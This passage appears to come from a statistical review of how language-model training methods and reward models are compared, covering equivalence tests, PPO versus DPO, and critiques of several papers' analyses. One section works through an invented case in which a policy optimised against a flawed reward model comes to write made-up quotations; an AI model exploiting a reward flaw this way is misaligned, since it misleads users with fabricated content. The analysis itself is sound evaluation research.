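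A correction is necessary when each result supports a separate claim. *PRISM* tests five effects and may report any of them as negligible, so it uses 98% intervals instead of 90%, which lowers the error rate of each one-sided test from 5% to 1%. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares eight models and runs TOST on each of the 28 pairs at the usual 5%. This is fine for claiming that all eight are equivalent if all 28 pairs pass, but it would be too lenient for listing which pairs are equivalent. The paper also treats the models' results on the same 62 questions as independent samples, which usually makes it harder for similar models to pass.

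### Equivalence tests in language-model research

Claims that language models are equivalent rarely come with an equivalence test. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None stated a tolerance in advance or released results on individual questions for the tasks in the claim. Ten used only words such as "negligible". Singh then applied TOST with a tolerance of 2 points to public results. Among older compressed models, mostly from 2023, 4.9% of comparisons showed equivalence, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and 69% supported neither conclusion. The inconclusive share was 78% for newer models from one company, even though compression had changed their answers much less.

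*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses TOST with a tolerance of 2 points on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. It rightly does not use TOST on an official test of 77 questions, because that test is too small. Even if two models differed on only two of the 77 questions, with each model getting one of them right, the 90% interval for the difference in their scores would be ±3 points, wider than the 2-point tolerance.

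Other papers used a sample size that didn't match their claim. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that two conditions are equivalent within 5 points, based on the average scores of three runs of each. The paper acknowledges that the runs differ only because of randomness on the server. Its confidence interval therefore omits the uncertainty from the choice of test problems, which is often larger.

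A more serious form of this problem appears in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* by He, Leng and colleagues (2025), who tested whether GPT-4o mini could replace a human annotator without changing how well a group agreed. They replaced one person at a time and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Their tolerance was a fraction of the difference between two groups of people. The model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) and failed on judging political statements (p = 0.155).

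These p-values are unreliable because He and colleagues used the number of bootstrap resamples as the sample size. The standard deviation of the resampled values is already the standard error, so dividing it by the square root of the number of resamples makes it far too small. A researcher could shrink it further just by drawing more resamples. On the film ratings, the p-value did tend to fall as the number of resamples rose, which He and colleagues took as a sign of stability.

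The failure on political statements is also hard to interpret. Average agreement was 0.098 with only people and 0.100 with the model, and this difference is far smaller than the average tolerance of 0.034. But the tolerance varied widely between repetitions (standard deviation 0.030), and the failure probably comes from repetitions in which the tolerance was close to zero. Random labels, which He and colleagues used as a check, also failed, but their p-value of 0.092 was lower than the language model's, so they came closer to passing. Replacing one of 43 annotators hardly changes the group's agreement, so on this dataset the measure was too insensitive to distinguish a good substitute from a random one.

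Sneiderman's *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) is a better example to follow. Many commercial services reveal only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. The paper tests whether this affects measurements of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. With a preset tolerance of 0.02 in calibration error, the full and shortened lists were equivalent for all four models, and the largest difference was 0.00006. Changing how the confidence score was calculated moved the error by 0.15 to 0.29, far beyond the tolerance.

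The audit also compared three pairs of conditions on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, using another measure of confidence and a tolerance of 0.015. All three results were inconclusive. For one pair, which differed in sampling temperature, the interval excluded zero. This was evidence of a difference, but it was unclear whether the difference was large enough to matter. The other two pairs would have passed as the same under the rule that an interval must include zero.

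### A report with three possible verdicts

The audit's results suggest a simple rule, which uses the 90% interval and the tolerance:

- **Equivalent:** the whole interval is inside the tolerance.
- **Different:** the whole interval is beyond the tolerance on one side.
- **Undecided:** the interval crosses a limit of the tolerance.

Here is how the rule works with a tolerance of 1 point:

| 90% interval for PPO minus DPO | Verdict |
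|---|---|
| −0.6 to +0.7 | Equivalent |
| +0.1 to +0.7 | Equivalent, with a small lead for PPO |
| +1.4 to +3.0 | Different |
| +0.3 to +1.9 | Undecided, though PPO is probably ahead |
| −2.5 to +2.8 | Undecided |

The second row can surprise readers used to significance tests. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a real case where listeners rated the output of two models on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229, inside the paper's tolerance of 0.25. One model was probably better, but by too little to matter by that standard.

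Dinno's software instead reports a "relevant difference" whenever the difference is significant and the equivalence test fails. This would include the fourth row if the 95% interval also excluded zero. "Undecided" is more accurate for that row because the true difference could easily be 0.5 points.

With several measures, the models count as equivalent only if they pass on all of them. If a large difference on any one measure is enough to call the models different, the team needs to correct for multiple comparisons when reaching that verdict. With two measures, it can do this by using 95% intervals instead of 90% for that verdict.

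After an undecided result, the team can collect more data, but it shouldn't keep adding prompts and retesting until the models pass, because each extra test is another chance of a false pass. If the team plans in advance to test twice, using a 95% interval each time keeps the total chance of a false pass at 5% or less.

The report should contain enough for a reader to repeat the test with another tolerance. Singh's proposed standard asks for the tolerance, the paired test, the share of discordant items, the sample size needed and the results on every item. A comparison of training methods should add the number of runs and the same-method control. Filled in for Gaikwad's test, with 1 point as an example tolerance, the report would look like this:

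| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | PPO and DPO produce functionally indistinguishable models |
| Tolerance and reason | None stated |
| Runs of each method | Apparently one |
| Judge | A reward model, possibly the one used in PPO training |
| Difference in win rate | +0.3 points, 90% interval about −0.5 to +1.0 |
| Discordant prompts | Not stated; 16 and 13 of 1,170 fit the figures |
| Prompts needed at 1 point | 2,140, if 2.5% are discordant |
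| Decision match | 99.7%, no interval |
| Same-method control | None |
| Results for each prompt | Not among the listed files |
| Verdict on the two models' win rates | Undecided at 1 point, equivalent at 1.5 |
| Verdict on the two methods | Undecided at any tolerance, without repeat runs |

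## Differences that matching results can hide

A finding of equivalence applies to the average over the tested prompts. Two models can pass the test and still differ clearly on a small group of those prompts, or write different responses that win comparisons equally often. They can also behave differently on a rare kind of prompt, perhaps one in a thousand, that the test didn't include.

### Groups of prompts

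In Gaikwad's second experiment, the win rates of ordinary DPO and the variant with a shifting reference differed by only 0.4 points overall, but by 10.9 points on the target prompts, such as ones with a known length bias. Gaikwad documents this experiment as sparsely as the main one and doesn't list the target prompts. It is also unclear what the variant changed, because the offset in ordinary DPO already differs between prompts.

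If the overall test included the target prompts and the models tied on all the others, the target prompts made up only about 3.7% of the test, or 43 prompts in a test of 1,170. With 30% of those discordant, the standard error is about 8 points, so a real gap of 11 points would usually not be statistically significant. At the same discordant share, an observed 11-point gap would reach p = 0.01 with about 170 target prompts. A team that cares about a small group therefore has to collect extra prompts for it, then weight them back down when computing the overall win rate.

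The theory behind the two methods suggests some groups of prompts to test. Yang and colleagues argue that when the reference model gives the worse response a much higher probability than the better one, a DPO policy may still give it the higher probability. PPO depends on how the reward model scores responses unlike any in its training data, so prompts on topics missing from the preference pairs are another group to test. The team can identify both groups before training. It should also include prompts where a mistake would do the most harm, even if they are rare in its traffic.

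Prompts should be grouped only by properties of the prompts themselves. Grouping them by whether the DPO model wrote a long answer is a bad choice, because a judge biased towards long answers would favour DPO on the long-answer prompts even if the models were equally good overall.

Each group needs its own tolerance and enough prompts to test against it. If the two models' results differ on 10% of a group's prompts but their true rates are equal, an 80% chance of passing requires 2,140 prompts in that group at a tolerance of 2 percentage points, but only about 340 at 5 points. A wider tolerance for groups than for the overall result is often the only practical option.

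Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant difference between identical models is 64%. The team can search half of the data for groups where the models differ, then test those groups on the other half. It should also check the same groups in the same-method control, because two runs of one method can differ by several points on a few hundred prompts.

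### Equal margins and different text

Two policies can have equal margins but assign very different probabilities to the same responses. Suppose the PPO policy gives a better and a worse response log-probabilities of −10 and −12, and the DPO policy gives them −40 and −42. The margin is 2 for both policies, but the PPO policy produces the better response about once in 22,000 samples, and the DPO policy is about ten trillion times less likely to produce it.

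Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and others in which DPO's implicit rewards grow towards infinity, often leaving even the preferred responses with almost no probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the lost probability may go to undesirable responses that don't appear in the data.

How much a drop of 30 in log-probability matters depends on the length of the response. Over 10 tokens, it makes each token about 20 times less likely on average, which is a drastic change. Over 300 tokens, it makes each token about 10% less likely on average, and the policy may only have shifted to slightly different wording.

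The team can catch such drops using the log-probabilities it already computed for the margins. It should report the average change per token separately for preferred and other responses. A large drop means that probability has moved elsewhere, but the team has to read the policy's outputs to find out where.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues measured how often preference-trained models give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, without adjusting for the reference model's probabilities. Most models did so in fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets. Length explains part of this, since longer responses have lower probabilities and people often prefer them.

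The reference model explains much of the rest. Let c be the reference log-probability of the worse response minus that of the preferred one. A DPO policy ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on that pair falls to

−log σ(βc)

When the reference model ranks a pair of responses wrongly, the DPO loss needed to correct the ranking depends on c, the gap between the two log-probabilities. With β = 0.1, the loss on the pair starts at 0.69 and has to fall to 0.47 if c is 5, but to 0.007 if c is 50. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had been corrected when validation loss was lowest. Two policies trained from the same reference model will therefore inherit most of its raw rankings and agree on them, whatever the training method. This is another reason to compare implicit rewards.

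Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses to training prompts. They did this over a single DPO run and across nine models trained with a modified loss that multiplied the reference term by a factor between 0 and 2. While the weights stayed close to the reference model's, accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the weights moved further away, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

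The single run is weak evidence because its win rates are within a few points of each other, and 500 prompts give a standard error of about 2 points. The nine models are stronger evidence because their win rates range from about 60% to 85%. The Ultra-DPO experiment from 2026 found a similar rise and fall using implicit rewards instead of raw probabilities.

Two policies with equal accuracy can have different win rates if one has moved further from the reference model. Two checkpoints on opposite sides of the peak in win rate can have the same win rate but very different accuracies. Reporting each policy's KL divergence from the reference model makes both cases easier to spot.

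### Scores as a training target

A policy trained against a reward model may move towards text that was rare or absent in the preference pairs used to test that model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough, because the reward model also has to be reliable on the text that the policy moves towards during optimisation.

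In an invented example, two reward models give identical scores, except that the second adds 1 point to answers that end with a made-up quotation. The reference model ends one in 1,000 responses this way, and without the extra point these responses score like the rest. On random pairs of its responses, the decision match is at least 99.8% and tau is at least 0.992, so the two reward models meet both of Gaikwad's thresholds.

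With the first reward model, the best policy still writes made-up quotations 0.1% of the time. With the second, the formula for the RLHF optimum gives

share = 0.001 × e^(1/β) / (0.999 + 0.001 × e^(1/β))

| β | Answers with a made-up quotation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% |

Making the flaw rarer gives little protection. If a kind of response starts as a share ε of the output, an error of β × log(1/ε) is enough to raise it to half. With β = 0.1, that is 0.7 points for a kind that starts as one response in 1,000 and only 1.4 points for one that starts as one in a million.

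This calculation describes the optimum, which real training may never reach. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified policy that wrong rewards on sufficiently rare responses hardly affect training. But for the proof to hold, those responses must be exponentially rarer the longer training runs. A model might therefore not learn to make up quotations in a short PPO run, but learn to do so in a longer run with the same reward model.

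### Distances between reward functions

Reinforcement learning researchers have looked for a distance between reward functions that predicts regret, the true reward lost by optimising the wrong function. Error on a test set can't predict regret. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* that low test error guarantees accuracy only on the test distribution, and that optimisation changes the distribution.

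*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC, which needs no policy training. It first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best. For a reward model that scores only complete responses, this amounts to subtracting the average score for each prompt. It then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted scores:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

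The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated scores and 1 for exactly opposite ones. The paper proves a bound on the regret of optimal policies and reports that the distance predicted how well policies performed, even in new environments.

EPIC has two known weaknesses. First, it combines situations at random, including ones absent from the learned reward's training data, so some of the scores it uses are inaccurate. To address this, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes DARD, which uses information about how the environment behaves. Second, Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret under their definition, which covers any pair of policies, not just optimal ones.

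STARC, a family of distances between reward functions, gives both upper and lower bounds on regret. It reduces each reward function to a standard form, divides that form by its size, and measures the distance between the results. In a finite environment, a small STARC distance guarantees low regret. Any other distance that gives both bounds can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

The guarantee is hard to use for language models. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^1,277 different 250-token responses, so a team can only use a sample to estimate the distance. In the quotation example, if scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the sample comes from the reference model, the EPIC distance is only 0.016. Any distance that weights responses by how often the reference model generates them has the same problem, because its regret bound becomes extremely loose for rare responses.

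EPIC and STARC also ignore differences in scale, just as tau and decision match do.

### Policies trained on similar reward models

Experiments confirm that reward models with similar test results can lead to different policies. *Helping or Herding?* trained 25 reward models per task and model size, varying only the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. Their accuracy on held-out pairs had standard deviations of only 0.3 to 1.2 points. The study then ran PPO on a summarisation task and regularly measured how similarly the reward models ranked new responses from the policy. The rank correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, so agreement measured before optimisation overestimated agreement afterwards.

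In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. They treated each model in turn as the "true" reward and measured how much of the possible gain a policy achieved when it trained on one of the others. More accurate reward models generally gave better policies, but policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could perform quite differently. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between accuracy and policy performance was only 0.47 for PPO and 0.66 for best-of-n sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, so these results may exaggerate the problem for ordinary training.

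One cause is that accuracy ignores the size of score differences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a policy can train arbitrarily slowly on even a perfectly accurate reward model if the model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. The paper's lower bound on training time depends on the variance of those scores, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses from the policy. The bound is ten times higher when the variance is a thousand times smaller. In the paper's experiments, an imperfect reward model with a higher variance could train a better policy than the true reward.

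Reward errors can also help by keeping a policy from stalling on a mediocre response. In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best response had a reward of 1 and a more common, mediocre one had 0.8. With correct rewards, the policy first put nearly all its probability on the mediocre response and stalled there. When the mediocre response wrongly got the lowest score, the policy went straight to the best one. They also used 13 reward models to train four language models, with three runs of each combination. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement after training stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for measures of accuracy that allow for harmless errors.

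A reward model's test scores can fail to predict how well it trains a policy. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that two reward models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, did about equally well on preference tests, but the larger one gave clearly better results in reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good PPO policies, which also matched a DPO model. The most important factor in that study was whether the reward model and the policy came from the same starting model. When they didn't, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy.

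A team that wants to treat two reward models as interchangeable should therefore test them under optimisation. One way that requires no training is to sample 16 responses per prompt, select the one each reward model scores highest, and have an independent judge compare the selections. PPO can optimise much harder against a reward model than choosing among 16 responses does, so models that pass this test may still produce different results under PPO. The test pairs should also include high-scoring responses. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy best predicted PPO results when measured on pairs where the preferred response ranked near the top and the other in the middle.

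### Behaviour too rare for the test

Suppose a team compares two models on n random prompts and never sees a certain kind of disagreement, such as only one model giving dangerous instructions. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of about

p = 3/n

| Prompts without a disagreement | Highest plausible rate | Cases in a million prompts |
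|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,170 | 0.26% | 2,600 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A company that answers a million prompts a month could see 2,600 such disagreements in that time, even if a test on 1,170 prompts found none. A single disagreement in the test raises the upper limit on the disagreement rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of test prompts.

The limit holds only if the prompts are independent and the judge detects every disagreement. If 3,000 prompts come from 100 conversations, and the models disagree on either all or none of the prompts in each conversation, the limit is 3/100, not 3/3,000. If the judge misses half of the disagreements, the limit doubles.

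Most importantly, the limit holds only for prompts like those in the sample. If two models behave differently only in Welsh, a million English prompts will not reveal the difference. Users may also phrase requests in ways that no test writer anticipated, and some will look for prompts that make the model fail. Gaikwad acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that two objectives without a common normal form can agree on one dataset and disagree when the data change.

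Testers can find a particular behaviour much faster with prompts designed to provoke it than with random ones. Those designed prompts can't show how often the behaviour occurs in use, so a team worried about rare harm needs both kinds.

### Answers that change at equal accuracy

On questions with known answers, the easiest extra check is to count the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues did this for compressed language models on seven tests. Accuracy moved by no more than about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed. On GSM8K, two of the compression schemes changed 12% to 30% of answers.

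Dutta and colleagues found that models are less sure of their wrong answers, which therefore change more often. This helps explain why gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. For one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of right answers and 13.2% of wrong ones changed on MMLU.

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right. If 5% of its right answers change, it loses 3 points. If 13% of its wrong answers change and 40% of those become right, it gains 2.1 points. Accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, although 5.1% of all answers have switched between right and wrong and another 3.1% have changed from one wrong answer to a different one.

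The count needs only the saved results for each question. But compression disturbs answers roughly at random, while a preference method may push them in a consistent direction, so there is less reason to expect changes between PPO and DPO models to cancel. The count also covers only questions with a definite answer, which leaves out most of what people ask a chatbot to write.

### Tests on the distribution of outputs

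Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for whether two models write responses with the same probabilities. They designed it for customers who want to know whether a company is really serving the model it advertises. It needs only samples of text, and it works as follows:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from both models.
2. For every two responses to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
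3. Add the average count within model A to the average within model B, and subtract twice the average between A and B.
4. Shuffle the responses between the models many times and recompute the result, to see how large it gets by chance.

Suppose every response is either "yes" or "no", and "yes" makes up 50% of model A's responses and 70% of model B's. Two responses from A match with probability 0.50, two from B with probability 0.58, and one from each model with probability 0.50. The distance is 0.50 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. It would be zero if "yes" were equally common in both models' responses.

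The test detected compression and hidden watermarks with a median power of 77.4%, using 25 prompts and an average of ten responses per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in 2024. Eleven produced different text from the official models, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model. Because it compares responses position by position, it also misses some differences in how words combine. If model A writes "yes, safe" or "no, unsafe" equally often, and model B does the same with "yes, unsafe" and "no, safe", both models use each word with the same frequency in each position, so the distance between them is zero. Gao and colleagues also tried measures that detect every possible difference, but these needed far more samples.

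For PPO and DPO models, the more likely problem is that the test is too sensitive. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after just 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It might well find a significant difference between two DPO runs with different seeds. The team should therefore compare the distance between methods with the distance between runs of one method, rather than rely on significance alone. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the outputs are the same, for the reasons given in the previous section.

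*DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative test by Zhu and others for cases where the tester has the reference model's probabilities. For each prompt, the test takes one response from the model under test and typically 100 from the reference model, then checks whether the single response ranks among them as if the reference model had produced it too.

A team that has trained both models can measure the difference more directly. It can sample responses from the PPO policy, compute each response's log-probability under both policies, and average the differences. This average estimates the KL divergence between the policies, which is zero only if they give every response the same probability. The only extra computation is one pass of each response through the DPO model. The team should also sample from the DPO policy, because responses that only the DPO model is likely to produce will rarely appear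 in the PPO samples.

KL divergence is hard to translate into visible changes. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares 802 altered copies of 19 models with their originals, using each pair's next-token probabilities on the same text. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between those probabilities, predicted how often the most likely token changed. The share of tokens that changed, divided by total variation, had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies.

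Average KL divergence was a poorer guide to the number of changed tokens than total variation, because a token's chance of changing grows with the square root of its divergence. If one token in 100 has a divergence of 0.2 and the others have none, the average is 0.002. If all 100 have a divergence of 0.002, the average is the same, but about ten times as many tokens will change. When Felicio compared compressed models across different base models and texts, the model with more changed tokens had the lower average KL in 11% of cases and the lower total variation in 1%.

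These copies differ fairly little from their originals, and preference training may not follow the same pattern. The team has both models, so it can also count the changed tokens. Even if only 1% of the most likely tokens differ, independently of one another, about 95% of 300-token responses will diverge somewhere at temperature zero.

### Searching for unexpected differences

The checks so far don't specify which prompts to use. To search for prompts that reveal differences, the team can run both models on a large, varied pool and sort the prompts by how far the models' token probabilities differ. The team then reads the responses to the prompts with the largest differences, or has a language model read them, and writes down possible patterns, such as "the DPO model refuses more medical questions". Each pattern needs a test on new prompts, because some patterns will appear by chance in any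 long list.

A search can reveal groups that nobody thought to define in advance. It takes more work than the other checks because the team has to collect and read thousands of responses from each model, then test each pattern on fresh prompts. The search should also include two runs of the same method with different seeds, so that the team can discard patterns that also appear between those runs. If the search finds nothing, the team still can't put a limit on how often the models differ, because a poor search can miss differences.

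## What controlled comparisons of training methods have found

Some researchers have compared training methods under matched conditions, and others have used algebra to argue that certain methods are the same. The measured differences range from almost nothing to more than 15 points, depending on the model size, the test and the hyperparameters. None of the studies below bases a claim that methods are the same on an equivalence test, but several include enough numbers for a reader to run one.

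### Twenty variants of DPO

In the largest experiment of the OxRL study, Li compared DPO with 19 alternatives, training a model five times with each method. All 100 runs started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The preference pairs came from that model's own answers to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems.

To limit false alarms across 19 tests, Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a difference counted only if its p-value was below 0.0026. These are some of the results on GSM8K:

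| Method | Average accuracy | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | +4.1 points | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60% | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| Hinge | 49.87% | +0.1 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.76% | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function gains almost nothing and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO. The experiment didn't show that any variant is better, but that doesn't mean the variants are the same.

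ORPO's lead of 4.1 points would have been significant in a study that tested only ORPO. The 90% interval for that lead runs from about +2.0 to +6.3 points, so without the correction for multiple comparisons, the verdict at a tolerance of 1 point would be "different". The correction is right for a search through 19 candidates, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. The real chance of detecting 0.8 standard deviations with five runs of each method is about 20%, even at the uncorrected 5% level. An 80% chance requires a difference of about two standard deviations, which is 4.6 points given how much the DPO runs varied. With the correction, it requires about 3.4 standard deviations, or nearly 8 points. Li would have needed about 80 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting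 a 1-point difference, even without the correction.

The same figures allow an equivalence test, and none of the 19 alternatives to DPO passes it at a tolerance of 2 points. The hinge variant came closest to DPO, with a 90% interval from −2.7 to +2.9 points. Every other variant would need a tolerance above 3 points to pass.

There is also direct evidence that the variants differ. Excluding SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest scorers, the averages of the other 18 methods have a variance of 5.8, while variation between runs alone would produce about 1.1. A ratio of 5.1 between these variances would arise by chance far less than once in 1,000 experiments. After subtracting the noise, the 18 methods have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, which is hard to reconcile with Li's estimate that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about 1 point.

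All of these calculations, including Li's p-values, rely on the published spread between seeds, which is doubtful because the seeding fault may have made some runs copies of others.

### Results that change with model size and test

Li also compared a smaller set of methods at four model sizes. The table gives GSM8K accuracy when only the requested answer format counts:

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
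|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.56% | 31.16% | 10.69% | 75.82% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.97% | 54.36% | 18.35% | 76.42% |
| DPO | 33.97% | 49.08% | 14.44% | 83.85% |
| SimPO | 26.08% | 38.67% | 6.90% | 85.82% |

At the smallest size, the models trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO each solved 448 of the 1,319 problems, though they could have disagreed on as many as 896 if they solved none of the same ones. Supervised fine-tuning was 5.3 points ahead at 1.5 billion parameters and 7.4 points behind at 7 billion. A team that tested only the smallest models might therefore have called the two methods interchangeable when their scores differed at larger sizes.

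SimPO rose from last place among these methods to first at 7 billion parameters. Li attributes this to model size, but the training technique also changed. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, while the main runs at smaller sizes updated every weight. Li repeated three methods with LoRA at 3 billion parameters to test whether it was the cause. The scores changed by at most 1.6 points, which makes LoRA an unlikely cause, though no run at 7 billion parameters updated every weight.

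The answer format is a more serious problem for the claim. When scoring also accepts other formats, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters with 84.99%, and SimPO comes fourth of five with 80.97%. SimPO's first place may therefore reflect how the trained model formats its answers more than how well it solves the problems. The 7-billion-parameter results are also effectively single runs.

Changing the test had an even larger effect. Five methods at 1.5 billion parameters were spread over 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, where they scored between 26.50% and 27.04%. Supervised fine-tuning came first on MATH and DPO last. If one of those two models was right and the other wrong on 20% of the problems, the 90% interval for their difference would run from −0.5 to +1.6 points. They would then pass an equivalence test on MATH with a 2-point tolerance,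 even though they differed by 5.3 points on GSM8K.

Such a pass may only mean that training didn't change the scores. On three general reasoning tests, the trained models averaged between 59.01% and 59.48%, while the starting model, without further training, averaged 59.30%. Li's MATH results don't include the starting model, so the close scores there may have the same cause. A team should include the starting model in its own comparison and give little weight to agreement on tests where that model's score matches the trained models' scores.

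### Eight methods with separate tuning

Li used default hyperparameters throughout, so a poor result could reflect either the method or its settings. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned eight methods separately, usually with six or more values of β and three or four learning rates. Every method started from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

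The eight methods fall into two groups. Pairwise losses, such as those of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Pointwise losses, such as that of ASFT, push the preferred response's score up and the other's down separately. Suppose a model scores the preferred response 5 and the other 3. DPO's loss is 0.13, and it doesn't change if both scores fall by 4, to 1 and −1, because the difference is still 2. ASFT's loss falls from 3.06 to 0.63, so ASFT training favors this change even though it doesn't affect the model's preference between the responses.

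On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whether a method was pairwise or pointwise mattered more than which method was used within either group. The four pairwise methods had win rates of 26.8% to 28.3%, and the four pointwise methods 20.8% to 23.2%, on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that uses a language model to judge responses against a fixed baseline and adjusts for length. The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.014, or 1 in 70, which is the lowest possible here because there are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four.

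The differences were much smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model. Gorbatovski and colleagues call the methods "statistically similar" at this size because their confidence intervals overlap. This is weak evidence of similarity, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is significant. In the same experiment, the pairwise group was ahead by 1.4 points on another chat benchmark, Arena-Hard, again with p = 0.014.

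The study also tested summarisation, where seven of the eight methods beat the reference summaries 90% to 93% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. With 500 prompts, if two methods tied overall but got different results on 10% of the prompts, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in their win rates would be ±2.3 points, too wide to show that they are equivalent within 2 points. Comparing the methods against such weak reference summaries also shrinks any measured difference between them.

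The maths results show a more convincing tie between two 14-billion-parameter models, with DPO averaging 32.78% over six tests and ORPO averaging 32.77%. Based on the published spread over four seeds, the 90% interval for the difference is about ±0.8 points, so the average scores are equivalent within a tolerance of 1 point. However, the seeds appear to control how the models sampled their answers, not how they were trained, so the result is little evidence of whether new training runs with the two methods would also score this closely.

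Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pairwise and pointwise methods differ only in some settings because pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to shift the scores of whole prompts. A large model on an easy task has capacity to spare, while a small model on a hard task does too badly with either loss for the choice to matter. They tested this idea by training tiny networks on artificial data, with 1,000 runs per setting. The pairwise losses did better only for networks of intermediate size, and only when some prompts had higher scores overall. Without such prompts, both kinds of loss reached identical accuracy at every size.

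The explanation fits these results, but a toy network is very different from a language model. The ranking also depended on how much supervised training came first. With only 3% of the supervised data, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO.

### Algebraic classes and measured scores

The second version of *OPAL* sorts methods into classes by their normal form, and Gaikwad calls methods in the same class algebraically identical. Several of these methods also appear in OxRL, so it is possible to compare the classes with the scores:

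| Pair of methods | Class in *OPAL* | Gap on GSM8K in OxRL |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO and ORPO | Same | 15.7 points |
| DPO and SPPO | Same | 2.8 |
| DPO and cDPO | Same | 1.0 |
| DPO and IPO | Different | 2.6 |
| DPO and KTO | Different | 0.7 |

Whether two methods share a class is a poor guide to how far apart they score. OxRL ranks SimPO last and ORPO first among its 20 methods, although they are in the same class. KTO has no normal form, yet its score was closer to DPO's than SPPO's or cDPO's were, and both of those methods are in DPO's class.

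Part of the explanation for SimPO and ORPO is that they don't belong in the same class. SimPO scores a response by log p, where p is its average probability per token (the geometric mean), times a constant. ORPO uses the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Both scores rise with p, so for a given policy they put two responses in the same order. But the margins differ:

| Probabilities per token | Difference in log p | Difference in log-odds |
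|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

ORPO treats these two pairs alike, while SimPO gives the second a margin almost six times as large as the first. Gaikwad's own rule gives two methods the same normal form only if their scores differ by a constant, but the ORPO and SimPO scores differ by log(1 − p), which varies from response to response.

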